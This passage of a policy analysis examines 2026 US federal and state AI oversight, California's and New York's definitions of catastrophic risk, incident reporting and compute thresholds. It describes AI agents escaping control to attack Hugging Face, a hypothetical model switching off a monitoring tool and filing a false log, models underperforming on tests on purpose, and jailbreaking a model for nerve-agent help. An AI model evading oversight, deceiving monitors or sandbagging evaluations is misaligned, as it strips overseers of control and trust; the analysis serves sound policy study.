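Meanwhile the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reportedly phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*). This came close to the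 licensing that the order had disclaimed.

The ban on foreign nationals suggests that officials saw the model as a national asset as well as a hacking risk. An American criminal could have used the same technique, so a government worried only about hacking would have had reason to restrict everyone. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his office's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But officials may have chosen export controls only because they were the quickest legal power available.

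The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. A White House official said the administration had met the deadline but would not reveal the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The June order had classified the benchmark and threshold, but not the framework. CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it as of 10 September.

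*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had defined neither condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, even though Chinese ones are among the models that worry Washington most. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch and limit their own employees' access during the review. If the report about employee access is right, the cyber scare has given officials some influence over how companies use unreleased models internally, which matters for far more than hacking.

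OpenAI did take part in the voluntary review. Altman called the government's examination of its Astra model a "productive process", according to AInauten's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. OpenAI was also one of the six companies that signed the White House's September accord, which relies on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

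### Oversight, adoption and acceleration

The warning about Mythos led to more oversight. CSIS judged that the June order would change little, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Jones Walker thought the framework looked like oversight but gave officials no power to say no. Both descriptions of the order are fair, but within weeks officials had forced one company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to limit a release, which would have been surprising from this administration a year earlier.

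This oversight had little basis in settled rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without an orderly process, the government would deal with companies case by case and might overreach in a crisis. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A company that gets a phone call from the commerce secretary has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

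The evidence for adoption is clearer. The NSA was using Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, and the June order directed officials to spread such tools much more widely. Not all of this adoption contributes to a race, since a rural hospital using a frontier model to fix its computers gives the US no advantage over China.

There is much less evidence that the warning sped up the development of more capable models. Its most visible effect on companies was to delay two releases, although a company can keep training its next model while it waits. The memorandum's plan for more computing power might speed up development somewhat, but the administration could well have wanted that even without Mythos.

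Concern about hacking also did not lead naturally to concern about larger risks. The head of a French think tank that briefs governments on AI reported that officials he met after Mythos considered cyber risk but went no further. Some asked whether even that was hype. He also saw a stronger push for technological sovereignty in the European Union, while safety seemed to fall further down the list of priorities. His account is based on his own meetings, and he has an interest in it because he wants more funding for such briefings. But the June order fits the pattern, since its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

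His experience is discouraging for people who expect discussion of concrete risks to prepare officials for larger questions. It is partly reassuring for those who fear an attention hazard, because an official who thinks only about hacking has not concluded that AGI would give its builder a decisive advantage. Still, the European reaction suggests that governments may start competing over AI without thinking about AGI.

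Other countries might respond differently to the same warning. The American president was already committed to winning the AI race, one adviser's phone call could delay an order, and the Pentagon was feuding with the company that gave the warning. Britain's intelligence agencies obtained access to Mythos Preview through AISI, whose main job is to test models, so an office concerned with safety was involved from the start. This doesn't show that the agencies saw the model any less as a weapon.

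Advocates may be able to influence which officials oversee hacking models, even though they can't change what the models are useful for. The June order lets the NSA decide which models the framework covers, although the agency has its own uses for the most capable ones. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency", where outsiders can see and question it. A civilian agency would receive the same alarming test results but wouldn't conduct hacking operations itself.

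## How California and New York define catastrophic risk

California and New York put their criteria in published law, while the federal government's benchmark for choosing models to review is classified. Both states require frontier developers to plan for "catastrophic risk" and report certain failures, and their definitions of the term have been practically identical since March 2026. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

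Unlike advocates giving a speech, legislators have to decide how large a bioweapons attack or cyberattack must be to count as a catastrophic risk, and how much the model must contribute to it. Their definitions leave out some of the harms that advocates used to argue for the laws.

### The parts of the definition

California's law is SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators rewrote in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. In both, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

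- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 41 would be large enough. Property includes intangible property, such as money in a bank account, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If hackers stole $300 million from a company and its market value then dropped by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count.

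Neither legislature defined "foreseeable" or "material", so it is unclear how to treat very unlikely disasters. A one-in-ten chance of killing 60 people has an expected toll of 6 deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8,000. A company could argue that a one-in-a-million risk is too small to be material, and a regulator could reply that the size of the disaster makes it material. The wording allows either reading, and which one a court would choose should matter to people who fear extinction.

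Both laws exclude the risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, which is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. Uplift studies make roughly the same comparison, except that under these laws a developer can't claim the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. The exclusion covers textbook information that a model repeats, but probably not a model's explanation of why a particular experiment failed. The laws also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

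The states' definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the NSA lawfully used a frontier model to break into a foreign network, neither state would treat that as a catastrophic risk. The states could hardly have regulated the NSA anyway, but this exclusion means their definition omits the uses of AI that governments are most likely to race for.

California and New York mostly require companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. But neither state forbids a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The company sets its own limits, and the state can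 penalise it for breaking them or for misleading the public about them.

### How the threshold changed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

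A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee. The final law lowered the casualty figure to more than 50. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The first version used 100 deaths or serious injuries, which some summaries still give, but the amendment adopted California's figure.

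| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, mid-2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Amended before passage |
| SB 53, final | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Replaced in March 2026 |
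| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The lower casualty figure makes the laws slightly broader, but it would rarely change whether an event qualifies, because a pandemic would exceed either number. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 mattered more. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, they added the exclusions for public information and federal activity and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill grew weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

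New York also scaled back its law. The first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current limits. Earlier drafts would also have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California kept its whistleblower protections, but neither state requires an audit.

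### What companies have to report

Both states require companies to report a "critical safety incident", and both list the same four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or theft or alteration of them, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
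- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't include deception in a test designed to elicit it.

SB 53's injury requirement has odd results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the company would not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt. But if a company loses control of a model, it must report the incident after a single injury, even though the definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50.

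California gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, and that period can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Suppose a company receives convincing evidence of an incident on 5 March and confirms it on 20 March. New York's deadline would be 8 March. California's would be 20 March if the company "discovered" the incident when the evidence arrived, or 4 April if discovery means confirmation. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

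New York has also adopted California's rule that large developers must send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, by default every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, but in New York the regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, has to agree to it. Officials get only the summary, and neither law gives them a right to inspect the model.

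Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones. They are for failing to publish, report or follow the framework, not for the disaster. If a model helped to kill 60 people but its developer had followed its framework and reported on time, the victims' families would have to rely on other laws.

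### Loss of control without the word AGI

Like SB 53, New York's law covers loss of control without using the words AGI or superintelligence in its definitions. Both laws also require a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The California legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and attribute such risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions". The word "malfunctions" makes an AI system that escapes its developer sound like any other faulty machine. New York's equivalent finding mentions catastrophic risks without listing any.

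The bills addressed loss of control more explicitly as they became weaker. Neither SB 1047 nor the first version of the RAISE Act listed evading control as a separate critical harm, though both covered serious crimes that a model committed largely on its own.

A legislator with no opinion about AGI could therefore vote for a law that covers one of the main fears of people worried about it. This is the best evidence that concrete-risk framing can address such fears. But once a risk passes the threshold, a company's duties are the same whether the disaster would injure 51 people or kill everyone. A company that thought its next model might seize power from humanity would have to describe that risk and what it was doing about it, but could then go ahead if its own framework allowed it.

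### Five invented cases

Suppose a man jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) and it gives him expert help in making a nerve agent that kills 60 people. Both laws cover this. In a weapons case, the model doesn't have to act alone, and the laws apply even if the developer had prohibited such use. The developer would have to report the attack once it learned of its model's part. If the nerve agent killed three people, the developer's duty to report would be less clear. The risk of mass death would have led to deaths, but fewer than the number that makes a risk catastrophic, and a court would have to decide whether the risk had "materialised". If the police arrested the man before he could attack anyone, the developer would probably have nothing to report. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

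A criminal who uses a model to attack a chain of hospitals could cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition if he reads each result and chooses the next step, because that is meaningful human supervision. If he only names the target and leaves the model to do the rest, the attack probably counts. An operation that runs for 15 hours with one human approval is somewhere in between, and neither law offers a test for it. This is a practical problem, because the attackers whom British officials described in November used AI agents with varying amounts of human direction. SB 1047 would have avoided it for critical infrastructure, because its definition included models that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack.

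Large-scale fraud might not qualify, because the loss has to arise from a single incident. If unsupervised AI agents stole $2,000 from each of a million people, the total would be $2 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the list of crimes. A prosecutor could argue that one group of agents running one scam is one incident, while the company could argue that a million victims suffered a million thefts. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the prosecutor, but the New York amendment has no such requirement. If thousands of unconnected criminals had each run their own agents, the argument for a single incident would be very weak. Even if one incident had caused all of the roughly $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for 2025, the total would have fallen short of the threshold.

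A company may also have to report a model that deceives it without hurting anyone, because deception is the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm. For example, a model writing code for its developer might switch off a monitoring tool and file a false log to hide this. Deceiving only a customer would not count. The behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. The company might reasonably decide that one false log doesn't show such an increase, or it might decide this to avoid reporting. Officials can't dispute the decision if they never hear about the log.

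Finally, companies and governments could hand over more and more decisions to AI for twenty years, until people could no longer run the economy without it or take back control. Some people who argue from AGI's stakes fear this as well as a sudden takeover. Neither law would cover it, because nobody could trace this outcome to a single incident, and the systems would not have evaded control that people gave up willingly.

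### The first real test

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The fullest account is in California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

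This was close to what people who worry about loss of control had predicted, and it happened at a Californian company while California's SB 53 was in force. Yet the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That conclusion is understandable given the law's wording. There was no known death or injury, and nothing suggested $1 billion in damage. The remaining criterion was deception, and agents can defeat a control by breaking out of a test environment without deceiving their developer.

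Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original, SB 1047. That bill would probably have covered the attack. Under it, a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested would have been a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. European law may also be broader. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though future incidents may not be.

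Bonta has had to get his information in other ways. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, he says OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. SB 53 required OpenAI to report such events only if they injured someone or met the other conditions.

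Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, citing the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, but not SB 53, on the front page of the complaint. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. He could still rely on a breach of SB 53, because unfair-competition law covers any unlawful business practice, but he does not appear to have sought a separate penalty under SB 53.

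Days earlier, four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, had also used unfair-competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the attorney general can seek. Their complaint cites both a false tip to the Philadelphia police and the possible death of every human being, so it brings arguments about the stakes of AGI into court under a consumer-protection statute.

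The attack also led to calls for a stronger law, some from OpenAI itself. In August the company said the state should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment think tank on implementing SB 53, recommends making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued, Newsom's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

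Outsiders can't yet tell whether any company has filed an incident report. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. New York's law is not yet in force, and its first annual report is due in 2028. If California's first total is zero, it could mean that AI did little serious harm in 2026 or that the state's definitions excluded incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

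## Compute thresholds and the misuse case for them

California's and New York's frontier laws apply to a company only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If someone used a smaller model to help make a nerve agent and then carried out an attack with it, these laws would not require the model's developer to report the attack to either state, regardless of the death toll. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

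Legislators like compute thresholds because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But training compute is an indirect measure of danger, and it works better for some dangers than others.

### How to calculate training compute

A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual estimate of the computing that training takes is

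C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, which makes six in all. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those count as active.

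Suppose a company trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. This takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations, just under the states' threshold. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. If this adds 20% more operations, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

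Both states count the extra 20%. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) adds the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that used for the original training run, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Both laws also apply to a developer that "intends to use" enough computing, so a company that already planned the reinforcement learning would have duties from the start of training.

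A model's design can affect its training compute as much as its size does. If the same model had 10^12 parameters but used only a tenth of them for each token, the first stage of training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

Outsiders often can't check these figures, because neither state makes companies publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, sometimes has to infer it from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. So a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 could easily have used 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, which fall on opposite sides of the states' threshold.

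### The thresholds and what they cover

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations for most models and a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though a company can contest this and officials can also designate a model below the threshold.

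| Rule | Threshold | Status | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, general models | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | None |
| 2023 US order, biological-sequence models | 10^23 | Revoked in January 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | At least 33 known by mid-2025, and more since |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Perhaps 30 (projection) |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California |

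The European figure is Epoch AI's count of publicly known models, one of which Meta was still training. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 belonged in the count. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, though several other models on the list had no estimate.

The figure for the states comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. These projections count a model and its later versions as one, so a regulator who treated each version separately would have more models to oversee. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

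The numbers grow this fast because the thresholds are fixed while training runs get larger. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the meaning of "frontier model" shifts over time, while the laws define it by a fixed number. This has become a political problem in Washington, where Anthropic has drafted a safety bill that sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he said in late November that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations used for leading models and would burden smaller developers.

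Sacks is probably right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were growing 4.6-fold a year, or about a hundredfold in three years. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore have suited 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25), and the states' threshold would be about 18 months behind. But the 10^25 threshold may not cover most of Silicon Valley, since a startup that only buys access to another company's model does no large training runs itself.

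### Dangerous models below the line

A criminal needs a model that is good at only one harmful task, and such a model may take far less training than one that is good at nearly everything. Biology is the clearest case. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations for its training, which is 22 times the revoked biological threshold but only about 2% of the states' threshold. Epoch AI looked for biology models above the lower European threshold and found none.

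Even a larger DNA model might fall outside the state laws, which cover only models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A company could argue that a DNA model is too specialised to qualify.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. That choice may affect how dangerous the model is more than the number of operations used to train it does, but a compute threshold does not measure what data was left out.

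Image generators take even less computing to train. Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the states' threshold. A law with that threshold will therefore miss many of the tools people use to make sexual deepfakes.

Lowering the general threshold to catch specialised models would also bring in many harmless ones. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary work, such as transcribing customer calls, filtering spam and predicting protein shapes. It concludes that limits strict enough to stop the attacks would significantly disrupt the ordinary work. The comparison is about controls on access to computing, which are more disruptive than reporting requirements, but a reporting law with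 a threshold that low would also cover both harmful and ordinary uses. Biden's order avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for biology.

Developers can also make a capable general model without exceeding the threshold by using distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a small model with 7 × 10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations, about 4% of the states' threshold, even if the larger model's training far exceeded it. The AI Act's recitals count computing used to generate synthetic training data, which should catch some distilled models, but California's definition doesn't mention it.

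Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuning would therefore take less than 2 × 10^24, yet that may be enough to remove the model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous specialty.

People can also get more out of a finished model by using more computing power on each problem. Suppose a model finds a way into a company's network in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%, with no extra training. Repeated attempts help hackers more than someone making a biological weapon, because hackers can see which attempt worked, while checking each answer about a weapon might take weeks in a laboratory.

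*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring a model's ability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and the compute it uses per task. If the weights were equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute could match another by using ten times as much compute per task. This is a better measure of ability than training compute alone, but it is weak as a legal trigger because a developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use on each task.

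### Why compute fits general systems better

Compute is a better guide to general ability. When Epoch AI inferred models' compute from their test scores, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.2, which is small given that the models ranged from under 10^24 to nearly 4 × 10^25 operations. The estimates were this close only because Epoch AI limited the comparison to models of similar efficiency.

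The relationship between computing and ability loosens as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a requirement of 2 × 10^26 operations would fall to the states' threshold after eight months and to the European one in just under three years.

There is much less evidence on dangerous abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. The biology trials compared people with and without AI, not models of different sizes, so they don't settle the question. AISI's Zero Energy results don't settle it either, because outsiders lack reliable figures for training compute and can't tell how much of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came from larger training runs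 and how much from better methods.

People who fear loss of control have two further reasons to prefer compute thresholds to capability tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that tests for dangerous abilities can't detect failures nobody has thought of. A capable model might also do badly on a test on purpose, but it can't change the number of operations its developer used to train it. If the danger is a system whose abilities may surprise everyone, it makes sense to pay attention to the largest training runs before there are test results.

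Compute thresholds therefore suit the argument from AGI's stakes better than the argument from misuse that legislators usually give.

### How the mismatch hurt SB 1047

California's SB 1047 combined a misuse argument with a threshold for the largest models. Its list of critical harms began with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but the bill covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

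Supporters had presented the high threshold as a reassurance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, stressed that ordinary startups need not worry because the requirements applied only to models costing over $100 million. It said the bill was meant for models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". It also opened with a letter from AI company employees who warned of human extinction. The committee therefore had general systems in mind, even though most of the harms in the bill were crimes that people might commit with a much narrower tool.

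In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

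Newsom's objection is hard to dismiss as a criticism of a law against misuse. SB 1047 would not have covered a small model trained on viral genomes, which would concern someone worried about engineered viruses. But Newsom named no small model that was already as dangerous as the large ones, and if one existed, that would have been a reason to add a rule for biology, not to leave the largest models alone. His objection would also have been much weaker against a bill openly aimed at AGI, because people's fears about AGI are not about small specialised models.

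It is unclear how much the mismatch between compute and risk influenced Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but no spending test. The legislature acknowledged his point in the bill's findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. He may have accepted SB 53 because it requires much less of companies than SB 1047 did, so a badly placed threshold does less damage.

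### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that a threshold is only needed to identify which models deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. The report suggests that compute may work best as an initial filter, since officials can estimate it early and may be able to verify it with data centre operators.

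A filter like this can save a lot of money. If developers released 1,000 models in a year and a proper examination cost $1 million, examining them all would cost $1 billion, while examining only the 30 above the threshold would cost $30 million. The burden on industry would also be limited, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that each would do so only once or twice a year.

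The filter defence works even for some kinds of misuse. If the largest models are the first to help with a dangerous task, examining them gives governments some warning before smaller ones catch up. In July AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so the warning might last about that long. But a specialised biology model could develop a dangerous ability that no general model has, and then there might be no warning.

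A compute threshold used as a filter is only as useful as the examination that follows it. Under the California and New York laws, large developers set their own criteria for danger and test their own models. Smaller frontier developers don't have to do either, and the laws don't require any examination of models below the threshold.

### Capability tests, money and whole companies

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have their own capability thresholds, which trigger stronger security and limits on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. The federal government also uses a classified cyber benchmark to choose which models to review. But legislators who want to rely on tests must first decide who has to run them. A rule that covered only dangerous models would not work,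 because nobody would know which models were dangerous before testing them. The cost of testing every model would be far too high, since Active Site's biology trial alone cost $1.9 million.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sensibly suggests that regulators keep compute as the trigger and use test results to adjust the threshold. If models at 5 × 10^25 operations began to pass tests that no model below 10^26 had passed before, regulators would lower the threshold. This still wouldn't cover biology models at 10^24 unless they had their own tests and threshold.

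A spending test is simple, but the amount of computing it exempts changes with prices. SB 1047's $100 million for 10^26 operations works out to $1 per 10^18 operations. If the price of computing halved, a company could use 2 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. As training got cheaper, the test would have protected smaller companies but also exempted new models as powerful as those the bill had once covered. The final version of the bill, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also had a $10 million test for developers who fine-tuned someone else's covered model.

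Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of whether its models are dangerous. Under SB 53's $500 million revenue test, a startup that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train the world's largest model without having to publish a safety framework. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could spend many months subject only to the lighter duties.

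Regulating the company as a whole would solve some of these problems. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained a frontier model has no duty to report incidents involving the small models it distils from that model. A rule for companies could extend a developer's duties to all its models, and to its internal use of them, once one model has crossed the threshold. Extra computing at the time of use would then make less legal difference, because the company would already be covered.

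The California report found general thresholds for developers mostly undesirable in 2025. Size alone would be a poor trigger, because a large company may do nothing risky with AI and a small laboratory may do something very risky. A rule that applied only after one very large training run would leave out most large companies, but it would still miss a small biology firm that had never trained a frontier model.

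California is still deciding whom to cover, a question Ziosi lists among the main design choices in putting SB 53 into practice. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Recommendations he released in November would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

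Standards that apply to every company would answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because they would cover small, specialised developers. But the state won't have enough testers to examine every model with equal care, so it will have to choose which ones to examine first. For general-purpose models, compute is probably still the easiest way to choose.

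## What happens to credibility when predicted harms do not arrive

Legislators in California and New York wrote their frontier AI laws to guard against disasters that have not happened. If several more years pass without an AI-assisted pandemic, opponents will say that the people who warned of one were wrong and that the laws should be repealed. The strength of that argument depends on why no such pandemic occurred.

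A predicted harm may not have arrived because it was never likely. People should then lose confidence in the reasoning behind the warning, and in whoever was surest of it. Someone may have prevented the harm, for instance by screening DNA orders, in which case repealing the precaution could bring the danger back. The harm may not have happened yet, and then how people should revise their views depends on how soon the warning implied it would come. Or it may have arrived in a milder form, such as an outbreak that killed twelve people when advocates had feared millions. That would suggest the advocates were right about how AI could contribute but overestimated the scale.

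When a predicted harm does not arrive, advocates of precautions tend to say that the precautions worked or that the harm is still coming, while their opponents say it was never likely. Evidence can sometimes settle the matter. If precautions worked, places that didn't take them should have suffered more, or inspectors should have found real faults in time to fix them.

### How far quiet years should lower belief

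Suppose someone thinks the annual risk of a major AI-assisted attack is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%, and that each year is independent of the others. If the risk is 5%, the chance of three quiet years is 0.95³, or 85.7%. If it is 0.5%, the chance is 0.995³, or 98.5%. After three quiet years, the probability that the higher figure is right is therefore

0.857 / (0.857 + 0.985) ≈ 47%.

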